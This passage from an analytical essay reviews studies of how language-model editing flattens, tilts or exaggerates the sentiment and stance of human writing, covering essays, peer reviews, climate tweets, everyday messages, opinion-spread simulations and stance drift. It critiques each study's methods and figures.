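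An earlier study, Huber and Niklaus's *CLEAR* (2025), used the same 86 essays and found no tilt toward positive language. Huber and Niklaus had models improve all three drafts of each essay, along with 402 other student essays and 89 very short arguments in English and German. They tested six open models but discarded two whose output was barely legible. The other four were Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), OLMo (7 billion) and two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3. All four are older than the models Abdulhai and colleagues studied.

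Huber and Niklaus measured sentiment on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). On average, Llama's edits lowered it from 0.13 to 0.11. They also worked out how much each text had changed relative to where it started:

shift = 100 × (sentiment after − sentiment before) / |sentiment before|

Just under half of the texts became more negative by over 20%. The rest split almost equally between those that became more positive by over 20% and those that changed by 20% or less. The median shift was −15%. The mean was +629%, but it is a poor guide to whether Llama made the essays more optimistic, because the formula divides by the original score, which can be close to zero. A text that goes from 0.001 to 0.02 has barely changed in tone, yet its shift is +1,900%.

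The German texts were an exception. All the models made them much more positive, so a result for English may not hold in other languages.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models made the texts more neutral. That may be right, but the original texts were slightly positive on average, so a model that made every text a little more negative would also bring the average closer to neutral. Separate results for texts that began negative would help distinguish these possibilities.

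The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Huber and Niklaus used a score that combines positive and negative wording, so the changes can cancel out if a model adds both. Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately and found that both had risen. The models also edited differently. Those in *CLEAR* shortened the longer essays by about 5 to 37%, mostly by merging sentences, while gpt-5-mini often added whole paragraphs, even in some of its grammar edits. A model that adds more text has more chances to introduce claims the author never made.

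Huber and Niklaus also report that the texts kept their meaning. They base this on automatic measures of tone and structure and on reading ten texts from each collection. They did not count how many essays changed position, but they noticed that when an essay cited references, Llama sometimes made up additional ones. In a forecast, invented evidence would make the author seem more confident than they had reason to be, without changing the probability.

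### Essays about money and happiness

An edited essay shows what a model does when someone hands it a finished draft. For their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues watched how people write when a model is available from the start. They paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Of these, 45 had no access to a model and 55 could use one as much or as little as they liked. (An earlier version of the paper, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, covered only 50 writers.)

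The researchers then divided the 55 into two groups, based on their chats, their essays and their own estimates of how much the model had written. Light users ignored the model or asked it only for information and advice. Heavy users relied on it to write much of the text. Judging from the paper's statistical tests, there were about 26 heavy users and 29 light ones.

The language model GPT-4o classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who had no access to a model. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

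This looks like flattening, but the researchers randomized only who could use a model, and participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, in which case many of the neutral essays would have been neutral anyway.

One of the printed conversations suggests that the writer sometimes supplied the neutrality. A heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The model wrote a balanced paragraph because the user had requested a balanced thesis. But the user had earlier asked the model for ideas, and several of them pointed toward the same compromise, so it's hard to say whose opinion the essay expresses.

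A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not, because those groups were assigned at random. If light users were neutral as often as people without a model, the 69% difference would shrink to about 33% (69 × 26 / 55). With so few writers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Asking the writers for their opinion before they began would also have helped. The questionnaire covered their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not their views on money and happiness, so the study can't show how far anyone's essay departed from what they believed, or whether the model drew more people away from "yes" or from "no".

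Light users' essays were much like those of people without a model, both in content and in how the writers rated them. But one light user's draft said that money "is not needed for happiness", and after two rounds of the model's feedback, the essay said that it "is not strictly necessary". A forecaster could pick up a similar hedge without asking a model to rewrite anything.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers. Satisfied writers have little reason to check whether a text still matches what they think.

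### Reviews of scientific papers

The third study looked at professional writing. Researchers review each paper submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, and score it from 0 to 10, where 4 is a borderline rejection and 6 a borderline acceptance. A detector made by the company Pangram classified about 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-written. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI.

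In Abdulhai and colleagues' results, the AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores than the human ones, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. That gap is 0.3 points, or about 7%, but they report it as a full point in their abstract and as 10% on the project's website.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a different full-point gap, in which AI-written reviews scored human-written papers a point higher than AI-generated ones. Pangram likewise found that papers with more AI text received worse reviews. So the AI-written reviews were more generous on average, but they did not approve of everything.

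Each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the 0.3-point gap, but differences between the reviewers might. Someone who lets a model write a review may be more lenient, or may not have read the paper closely enough to find its faults. The detector examined only the text of the review, so it can't rule out that a reviewer chose the score and then had a model write the reasons.

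Abdulhai and colleagues argue that these reviewers had good reason to be careful, because the conference banned AI-generated reviews and other experts could see who had written each one. According to ICLR, however, reviewers could use a model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

The reasons in the reviews differed more than the scores did. AI-written reviews were 58% less likely than human ones to criticise a paper for being unclear, but more than twice as likely to list as a strength that other researchers could repeat the work. A similar change in a risk report could alter which dangers it emphasises, even if every probability stayed the same.

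## Climate posts and everyday messages after rewriting

A social media post may make only one claim, so a model that rewrites it has fewer chances to change the argument than it would in a student essay. But readers often judge from a post's tone how worried the writer is. Researchers have measured how rewriting by a model affects that tone in short messages, first with tweets about climate change and then with a wider range of everyday writing.

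### Fifty thousand climate tweets

Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School published *Echoes of authenticity* in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025. They had a language model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, before people commonly wrote with chatbots, keeping each paraphrase within Twitter's character limit. They then used software to score the sentiment of both versions.

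Rewriting made strongly negative tweets less negative and strongly positive ones less positive, according to Maddox's *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (2026). The negative tweets changed more, so the average sentiment rose. Maddox calls the rise small but gives no figure. Eshghi described it as an "overall shift towards positivity" in comments published by the technology news site DIGIT.

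That description makes the result sound like softening, but uneven flattening has the same effect on an average. Suppose the software scores sentiment from −1 to +1, and a model rewrites one bleak tweet and one hopeful one:

| | Bleak tweet | Hopeful tweet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| After uneven flattening | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| After softening | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

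The two averages are identical, and only the hopeful tweet shows which kind of edit took place.

A model that weakens positive and negative sentiment equally can still raise the average score if most of the originals are negative. Three tweets at −0.8 and one at +0.8 average −0.4, and halving every score raises the average to −0.2. Wang and colleagues looked at positive and negative tweets separately and found that both moved toward neutral, so their result is flattening with a slight positive shift.

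Some of the flattening may come from rewording itself. Sentiment software makes mistakes, so some of the tweets it scores as most extreme got those scores by accident, and almost any paraphrase of them would get a milder score. In Chen and Chen's data, machine-translating messages into German and back reduced the variation in emotional intensity that software could correctly detect more than polishing by Llama-3.1-8B did. It fell from 0.58 to 0.46 after translation and to 0.53 after polishing. A mechanical paraphrase of the climate tweets would help separate this effect from the model's own.

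The shift in the Warwick study persisted when the researchers changed the instructions. Telling the model to preserve the sentiment didn't prevent it, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, and Maddox reports the same for a prompt that focused on grammar and for a more advanced model. Amazon product reviews became more neutral too. The grammar result is a little surprising, since models that only corrected grammar changed the student essays much less than models that rewrote them. Perhaps the prompt still asked for a paraphrase, which would leave more room for changes. The main results come from an old model, since IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* (2023) covered a first version of the study in October 2023.

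A larger problem is that negative wording is an especially poor guide to bleak forecasts about the climate. Someone who tweets that global warming is a hoax invented by liars is using very negative language but probably expects the climate to be fine, so a model that makes the tweet more neutral probably isn't softening a bleak forecast. The sentiment scores can't show how many of the negative tweets were warnings and how many were attacks on people who give warnings.

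Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, used software that distinguishes fear from anger. They gave four models about 23,000 climate posts from Twitter and Reddit and asked each model to continue the post as its author or reply to it. They conclude that models weaken negative emotions, often shifting them toward neutral or positive ones.

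Their figures for Google's Gemma 2 look more like flattening. When Gemma continued the posts, 38% of the fearful ones stayed fearful and 34% of the angry ones stayed angry, but only 10% of the joyful ones stayed joyful. More than half of its replies to both positive and negative posts were neutral. Continuing a post differs from editing it, but it resembles expanding a short warning at an author's request.

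Wang and colleagues also checked whether the flattening could mislead other researchers. They repeated an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected sentiment in climate tweets, once with the original tweets and once with the paraphrases. Several relationships kept their direction, but some became weaker, and the statistical importance of certain factors changed. Someone who tracks public alarm about the climate could therefore mistake the effect of chatbot use for a drop in alarm.

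The researchers propose two remedies. The first is a program that estimates the original tweet's sentiment from the paraphrase's sentiment. Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment* describes an earlier version of the work that already included this idea. The second is to train the language model further so that its paraphrases keep more of the original feeling. ScienceBlog reports that the estimates recovered the original tone and that the extra training "showed promise".

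The first remedy could help a researcher who has thousands of tweets and knows which ones a model rewrote. It is less useful to someone reading a single warning. It also requires different originals to remain different after rewriting, and Chen and Chen found that they often don't.

### What a reader can still tell about the writer

Chen and Chen treat polishing as a channel between a writer and a reader. For example, an angry writer drafts a message, a model polishes it, and the reader has to judge from the polished text how angry the writer was. If the reader judges less accurately than from the original, the channel has lost information.

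The researchers used 33,841 English messages, including tweets, online comments and reactions to news stories. They treated human annotations as the true answers about traits such as how toxic (hostile or abusive), polite or distressed a message was. Four small open models polished the messages in response to the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." The readers were also programs, trained on the original messages and the annotations.

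Chen and Chen call the share of information that gets through *retention*:

retention = (correlation between readings of the polished text and the annotations) / (correlation between readings of the original text and the annotations)

A correlation of 1 means the software ranked the writers perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the true one. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. Irony, sentiment and topic are categories, so for those the researchers measured how well the software classified the messages.

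The table shows retention for two of the models and for translation into German and back. The last column shows the average loss of retention, in percentage points, for each 10% of the words that an edit changes.

| Signal | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation | Points lost per 10% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 94% | 42% | 92% | 9.7 |
| Politeness | 97% | 67% | 89% | 7.8 |
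| Emotional intensity | 98% | 93% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Distress | 101% | 86% | 98% | 2.1 |
| Empathy | 105% | 95% | 100% | under 1 |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 97% | under 1 |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 99% | under 1 |
| Topic | 99% | 98% | 98% | under 1 |

A value above 100% means that the software did slightly better with the polished text.

Sentiment stayed stable in the everyday messages but shifted in the climate tweets, probably because Chen and Chen's software used only three categories. A message that went from furious to mildly annoyed would count as negative both before and after rewriting.

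Retention is an average over all writers, so it can't show who loses most. For that, Chen and Chen drew a *compression curve*. They divided the messages into ten groups, from least to most toxic, and compared the average reading of each group before and after polishing. If polishing had no effect, the points would fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. The actual points bend, so the researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a point k:

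polished reading ≈ a + b₁ × min(original reading − k, 0) + b₂ × max(original reading − k, 0)

Here, a is the polished reading at k, b₁ is the slope below k, and b₂ is the slope above it. For toxicity under Llama-3.1-8B, b₁ was 0.59 and b₂ was 0.06. Two mild comments one unit apart would end up about 0.59 apart, while two very hostile ones would end up only 0.06 apart. Politeness showed the same pattern more weakly, with a slope of 0.88 among polite messages and 0.42 among rude ones. The name comes from audio engineering, where a compressor narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages.

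Chen and Chen call a change a *shift* if a reader can learn to undo it, for instance because the model makes every message sound calmer by the same amount. They call it a *collapse* when messages that differed a great deal become almost the same text, which happens where the curve is nearly flat.

Retraining the software on polished text can only undo a shift. It recovered 39% of the loss for toxicity and 54% for politeness, but none for distress or emotional intensity, although less had been lost there. These figures show only what one kind of program could learn, and a better reader might recover more.

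Knowing that a model had edited the text hardly helped in judging what the writer had felt. When Chen and Chen told a separate language model that an AI assistant had polished each message and asked it to judge the original writer's feelings, it recovered only 6% of the loss for toxicity. Readers can learn from labels like the EA Forum's that a model was involved, but if they are no better than the software at this task, the label won't help them judge how strongly the author felt.

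Distress matters more to a forecast than hostility does, and the distress results are evidence against softening. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the reactions to news stories, the software rated the calmest fifth of writers as more distressed by 0.61 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between a writer and the average) and the most distressed fifth as more distressed by 0.27. Both groups sounded more upset, but the gap between them narrowed by about a third of a standard deviation. The models' tendency to add emotional words, seen in the student essays, may partly explain the increase. Qwen3-14B changed much less, shifting the average readings by no more than 0.19 standard deviations on any of the graded signals.

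Llama-3.1-8B reduced signs of anger but increased signs of distress, though both count as negative sentiment. A rewritten warning could therefore sound less angry and more worried than the draft. The climate tweet study would not show this change because it uses a single scale for good and bad feeling.

### Asking the model to keep the tone

Chen and Chen also tried a request that should have prevented the problem by telling the model to preserve the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity", including how angry or distressed the message sounded. They compared this with the ordinary request to polish and with requests to correct only the grammar or to sound more professional.

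| Model | Request | Words changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained | Distress retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Fix grammar | 3% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish, keep exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | More professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fix grammar | 6% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
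| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish, keep exact tone | 37% | 64% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 78% |

Qwen3-14B kept the tone by barely editing. It changed fewer words than when it was fixing grammar, so the author got the original tone but hardly any polish. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote as much as before. It preserved more of the hostility, but did no better on distress. (The drop from 86% to 82% is small enough to be chance, since only 372 texts tested that signal.)

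Both models did the most damage to the text when asked to make it sound more professional. This is worrying because it is a natural request from someone turning rough notes into a report on a serious risk.

Chen and Chen tested four small models and no commercial assistants, which may be better at keeping a tone while improving the prose. They also did not ask people to read the polished messages. But their results suggest that an author should check whether a model followed an instruction about tone, even if it appears to have done so.

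### Warnings that depend on tone

Some writers use capital letters, exclamation marks and intensifiers (words like "very" or "extremely") to convey how likely or how close a danger is. Llama-3.1-8B removed exclamation marks from 71% of the messages that had them and intensifiers from 65%.

Removing an exclamation mark usually changes only the tone, but deleting "very" from "very likely" would probably make readers infer a lower probability. However, Chen and Chen counted intensifiers of every kind, and a model may be less likely to delete "very" from "very likely" than from "very stupid".

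Tone also helps readers compare writers. Chen and Chen simulated a search for the most hostile tenth of writers when half of all writers polish their messages with Llama-3.1-8B. The search found 73% of the hostile writers who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished their messages. Rankings by distress and emotional intensity barely changed in the same simulation, so polishing probably hides the most worried forecasters much less than it hides the most hostile writers.

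Models narrow style as well as feeling. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The variance in the texts' complexity generally fell, by 21 to 50%, while their meaning hardly changed by an automatic measure. (A similar measure did not detect the change when models removed the uncertainty from clinical documents.) In other collections, rewriting made it harder for software to infer who the author was, and the software classified more Republicans as Democrats. In the United States, where the parties disagree about climate change, that could affect who trusts a climate warning even if the forecast stays the same.

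One of Chen and Chen's examples happens to contain a forecast. A commenter predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and Llama-3.1-8B changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". A polish is meant to remove the insult, but this one also removed the cause and the word "soon". The polished version expresses the same certainty that something will happen, but a reader can't tell whether the writer expects it next week or in ten years. The omission would have been easier to notice if the commenter had written something more specific, such as "before the end of the summer".

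## Edited posts on contested topics and their spread through a network

Sentiment scores can confuse climate warnings with attacks on those warnings. Using posts whose positions people have already labelled avoids this problem. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models edit such posts and measured how far the edits moved them toward one side. They then calculated how public opinion might change if many people's posts were edited the same way.

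### Nine models and thirteen topics

The texts came from two public collections, one of tweets and one of single-sentence arguments from the web, which together cover 13 topics, from gun control to nuclear energy. The models improved the tweets and turned the arguments into posts. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

The models had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For each tweet, they received three requests: to improve it, to make it more engaging and to write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times, producing 15 versions of every tweet. Eight of the nine models have freely downloadable weights, and the other, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, is commercial.

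Software scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, it used embeddings to find the average position of the texts that people had labelled "in favour" and the average position of those labelled "against". It then scored a new text by which average it resembled more. Tsirtsis and colleagues combined five versions of this software, giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and the combination put 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments on the right side. The tilt of an edit is the score afterwards minus the score before:

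tilt = y − x

These scores measure the software's confidence about which side a text takes, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the text takes it. In one tweet, a user asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails but promised to vote for her anyway. Qwen3-32B's version kept both the request and the promise but had a more cheerful tone, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Most readers would probably see the same position in both.

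Tsirtsis and colleagues used equal numbers of posts from each side to test whether the models only made posts clearer. If they had, opponents' scores would have fallen about as much as supporters' scores rose, leaving an average tilt near zero. Google's Gemma 3 12B produced a clear average tilt on all six tweet topics, toward "in favour" on five and against atheism on the sixth. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few had no clear tilt on some topics.

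The main analysis leaves out every edit that the software classified as taking the opposite side from the original post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their views. That makes sense for a short post with an obvious reversal, although a writer in a hurry could miss a subtle one. Leaving out reversals also removes the largest changes, so the main results probably understate how much the models altered the texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the reversals included.

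They also published how often each of the nine models reversed a text, which is the easiest way to compare topics. The table shows the average rate across the models.

| Topic | Text in favour became against | Text against became in favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Improving tweets** | | |
| Feminism | 1% | 41% |
| Climate change | 3% | 37% |
| Abortion | 3% | 12% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2% | 8% |
| Donald Trump | 6% | 7% |
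| Atheism | 11% | 2% |
| **Drafting posts from arguments** | | |
| Abortion | 3% | 27% |
| Gun control | 1% | 24% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 2% | 23% |
| Nuclear energy | 1% | 17% |
| Minimum wage | 2% | 13% |
| School uniforms | 4% | 9% |
| Cloning | 4% | 5% |
| Death penalty | 17% | 1% |

Some of these reversals are probably mistakes by the software, but random mistakes would affect both columns. One column is more than ten times the other on feminism, climate change and the death penalty, while the two are close on cloning and Donald Trump.

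Many of the tilts match liberal opinion in the United States, but politeness may explain others. If a model removes the insults from a tweet about a politician, the rest can look like support, whoever the politician is.

People often oppose nuclear power because they fear accidents and waste, so an edit that turns such an argument into support presumably makes the future look safer. The models' edits on climate change seem to have had the opposite effect.

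### What "in favour" means for climate change

The label "in favour" of climate change means that a tweet's author was judged to support the proposition "Climate Change is a Real Concern". It comes from *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016). At least eight people judged each tweet, and the researchers kept it only if 60% or more of them agreed. *A Semi-Supervised Approach to Detecting Stance in Tweets* (2017) includes an example of an "against" tweet, which claims that one volcano pollutes more than humans do.

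A tilt toward "in favour" therefore means that a post expresses more concern about the climate, or at least less doubt. All nine models moved posts in this direction much more often than in the other. They turned sceptical posts into concerned ones between 15% (gpt-5.6-luna) and 57% (Gemma 3 12B) of the time, and concerned posts into sceptical ones between 0.6% and 6% of the time.

This looks like the opposite of softening, but some of it may come from models misreading sarcasm. One sceptic mocked the United Nations for worrying about "ice cracking in the summer", adding "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag that called climate change a hoax. Mistral's small model Ministral 3 8B turned the post into a sincere warning, citing "new research" that the sceptic had not mentioned and replacing the hoax hashtag with #ClimateAction. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.97.

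The way Mohammad and colleagues collected the tweets may have made such mistakes more likely. They searched for hashtags such as #globalwarminghoax, then removed those hashtags from the end of each tweet so that software couldn't rely on them. Human judges could still tell what the tweeters thought, but the models had less information than the tweeters' followers did.

The climate sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 26 posts from each side. The scoring software classified 92% of all the climate tweets correctly, but it scored only 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that weights both sides equally, which suggests that it made more mistakes on the less common sceptical tweets.

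There is a larger gap in the evidence about people who were already worried. The reversals show what happened to sceptics, but a post that warns about the climate can become much calmer without changing sides. If a model changed "it is too late to save the Arctic ice" to "we must act now to save the Arctic ice", the author's forecast would go from hopeless to hopeful. Both versions would still treat climate change as a real concern, and the second might even get a higher score because it sounds like a campaign slogan.

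These results are compatible with the Warwick study's finding that rewriting makes climate tweets more neutral. If a model turns a furious tweet calling climate change a hoax into a polite one about protecting the planet, the Warwick method records a less negative tone, and the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues records a shift from scepticism to concern.

### Do models edit toward their own opinions?

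Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write a statement containing the words "I believe that" on every topic, and scored the statements with the same software. These stated opinions had a correlation of 0.41 with the tilts. Models tended to push posts toward the opinions they stated, but differences in stated opinion accounted for only about 17% of the variation in tilt (0.41²).

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that a model's stated opinion influences its edits. The correlation could also have other causes. A model learns its statements and its editing habits from the same training text. Also, if the scoring software tends to rate a model's prose on some topic as supportive, it will raise both scores together.

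Atheism is the main exception. The models' own statements were favourable to atheism, but their edits tended to push posts away from it. When one tweet said that Jesus "wasn't real", Gemma 3 12B's version said that his story "continues to inspire". Perhaps the model removed the atheism while making a blunt post about religion more respectful. In contrast, gpt-5.6-luna turned 3.6% of the posts against atheism into posts in favour of it and only 1.5% the other way.

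A model's stated view of a risk is therefore a weak guide to how it will edit someone else's writing about that risk. A model that rates a danger as high might still tone down an author's warning about it.

### How small edits could add up

A tilt that is too small for any author to notice could still matter if millions of people read edited posts, change their minds slightly and then write posts of their own. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It works like this:

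1. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1.
2. Everyone posts their current opinion, and an AI assistant edits each post.
3. Everyone reads their neighbours' edited posts and assumes that these express what the neighbours think. (A neighbour is anyone whose posts influence them.)
4. Everyone forms a new opinion, which is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the posts they have just read.
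5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the average opinion stops changing.

The weight that people give to their starting opinion is their stubbornness, λ:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited posts

In the simplest version, the assistant keeps a share m of the opinion in each post and pulls the rest toward a fixed point ν, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the neutral point:

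edited post = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The neutral point ν is neutral only in the sense that an opinion already equal to it comes through unchanged. It could be anywhere on the scale.

In an example with invented numbers, everyone in a population has an alarm level of 0.7 about some danger and a stubbornness of 0.2. The assistant moves each opinion it edits 10% of the way toward 0.3. After one edit, a post expresses an alarm level of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, a drop of 0.04 that few people would notice.

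After reading such posts, everyone's alarm falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.668. They write their next posts from this lower level, and the assistant reduces the alarm in those too.

| Round | What people think | How their posts read |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.596 |
| Long run | 0.586 | 0.557 |

The fall stops at about 0.59 because everyone still gives some weight to the 0.7 they started with. By then, alarm has dropped by 0.114, nearly three times the effect of one edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved a general formula for this:

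long-run change = (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × change from one edit

In the example, that is 0.8 / 0.28 × (−0.04) = −0.114. The formula also holds when people's opinions differ, as long as everyone is equally stubborn and influences others as much as others influence them.

Stubbornness makes a large difference. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.2, alarm would settle at 0.664, so the long-run change would be slightly smaller than the change from a single edit. With no stubbornness, everyone would end up at the assistant's neutral point, 0.3.

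The assistant in this example pulls opinions toward a neutral point, which softens the views of a population that starts at 0.7. A complacent population that started at 0.1 would become more alarmed and settle at about 0.16. If the neutral point were 0.9, which is closer to the direction of the climate results, the population at 0.7 would rise to about 0.76. The mathematics accounts for how a tilt can grow, but the tilt's direction depends on how the assistant edits individual posts.

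### What happens with more realistic assumptions

The example assumes that the assistant edits every post. Chen and Chen cite estimates that about 38% of posts on question-answering and blogging platforms show signs of help from a language model, compared with under 3% on Reddit. If the assistant edited 38% of the posts each person read, alarm would settle at about 0.65. At 3%, it would hardly move, ending at 0.695.

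Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, in which the assistant edited only some users' posts. They replaced the simple edit formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits on each topic. Users started with a range of opinions, mostly near 0.25 or 0.75, and differed slightly in stubbornness.

When 60% of users edited their posts, the average opinion still moved in the direction of the tilt. On climate change, the simulated population became more concerned. In the most extreme case, the long-run change was about nine times the average effect of a single edit, but a ratio like that can be large because the average effect was so small. Users' opinions moved most when the population was almost evenly split and the assistant favoured the minority.

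In another set of simulations, people became less stubborn when their neighbours' posts were far from their own starting opinion, and less likely to use the assistant as their views became more extreme. Average opinion moved further in the direction of the tilt when people with extreme views were quicker to stop using the assistant, and less far when disagreement reduced stubbornness more quickly. Both results are the opposite of what the simple formula suggests, so it may be unreliable for a population whose habits change.

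All these simulations assume that readers take edited posts at face value. Readers who know about the tilt might correct for it, and others might misread the author in a different way. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* that help from a model made writers seem more extreme to readers, which is hard to reconcile with an assistant that pulls everyone toward the middle.

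The simulations also leave out all other influences on people's opinions, such as reading the news or living through a flood. In a real population, one serious outbreak could raise alarm about pandemics far more than edited posts had lowered it. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend studying outside events as well, and say that a large user study on a real platform would help measure the effect on a network.

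The Oxford Internet Institute announced the research under the title *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026). The evidence that models slant individual posts comes from experiments on real text, but the evidence about effects at scale comes entirely from mathematics and simulation. A platform could also add its own slant. In the same paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a bias in the chatbot Grok's explanations of posts on X to one line of its instructions.

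### When a position becomes more extreme

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found in *Stance Drift* that models often turn moderate positions into extreme ones. By contrast, an assistant that pulls opinions toward one fixed point brings people closer together.

In the experiment, a message passed through a language model twice, as when one person uses a model to write an argument and another uses a model to interpret it. The model was given a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions on it, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that position. The same model then read the argument, with no memory of having written it, and chose which of the five positions the argument expressed.

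Liu and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every position on each of 112 propositions, with nine models. They measured how often the position at the end matched the one at the start. Guessing would score 20%, and no model scored above 70% with the standard instructions. Here are the results for GPT-5.4 and the two models that scored highest overall, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B:

| Starting position | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 |
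|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Agree | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| Neutral | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Disagree | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Disagree strongly | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Average | 69% | 68% | 59% |

GPT-5.4 nearly always preserved strong positions but rarely preserved moderate ones. It turned moderate positions into strong ones on the same side about 82% of the time, and strong positions into moderate ones less than 1% of the time. All nine models strengthened positions more often than they weakened them, and for seven of the nine, strengthening was the most common error. The other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Gemma model, most often erred by reversing the position.

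If the same happens with forecasts, a writer who is somewhat worried about a pandemic could come across as very worried, and one who is fairly relaxed could seem to dismiss the risk altogether, which would be the opposite of flattening. However, the models in this study were writing new arguments, and a short passage in favour of one side tends to sound confident. A model editing an author's own draft can keep the caveats already in it.

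Liu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors, including giving the models examples and asking them to check their work. Most made little difference. The most successful was telling GPT-5.4 to review its answers as an impartial third party and letting it reason for longer. This raised its average from 59% to 78%, though the most common change was still that positions became stronger.

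Because a model both wrote and read the arguments, an error could come from either step. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When GPT-5.4 had written from the position "Disagree", the readers mostly recognised moderate disagreement, but GPT-5.4 itself read the arguments as strong disagreement. In those cases, the exaggeration came from the model's reading. A person would have understood the arguments better by reading them directly than by asking the model about them.

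In the first step, GPT-5.4 was supposed to argue from the position "Agree", a moderate stance, that people should abandon AI, but the majority of readers judged that all 20 of its arguments opposed the idea. Someone who leans toward abandoning AI probably has a bleak view of its future, and these drafts would have given readers the opposite impression. Such reversals were rare, occurring only about 2% of the time across all 112 propositions.

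## Whether preference training makes models optimistic

Dolezal and colleagues blamed the cheerfulness of AI-written websites on the way developers train models. Mathematically, preference training could turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a model. But there is little evidence on whether raters favour hopeful writing in the first place.

### How a small preference can grow

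Suppose a model is about to write the last paragraph of a report on pandemics and is equally likely to produce a hopeful ending or a bleak one. Raters compare the two endings, and 55% choose the hopeful one. The developer then trains a reward model, the program that imitates raters' judgments, to give each ending a score called a reward. The standard method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often raters choose each answer:

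share who choose the hopeful ending = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 0 would mean an even split, and a gap of 0.2 corresponds to 55%.

Next, the developer adjusts the language model so that it earns higher rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

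new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / total

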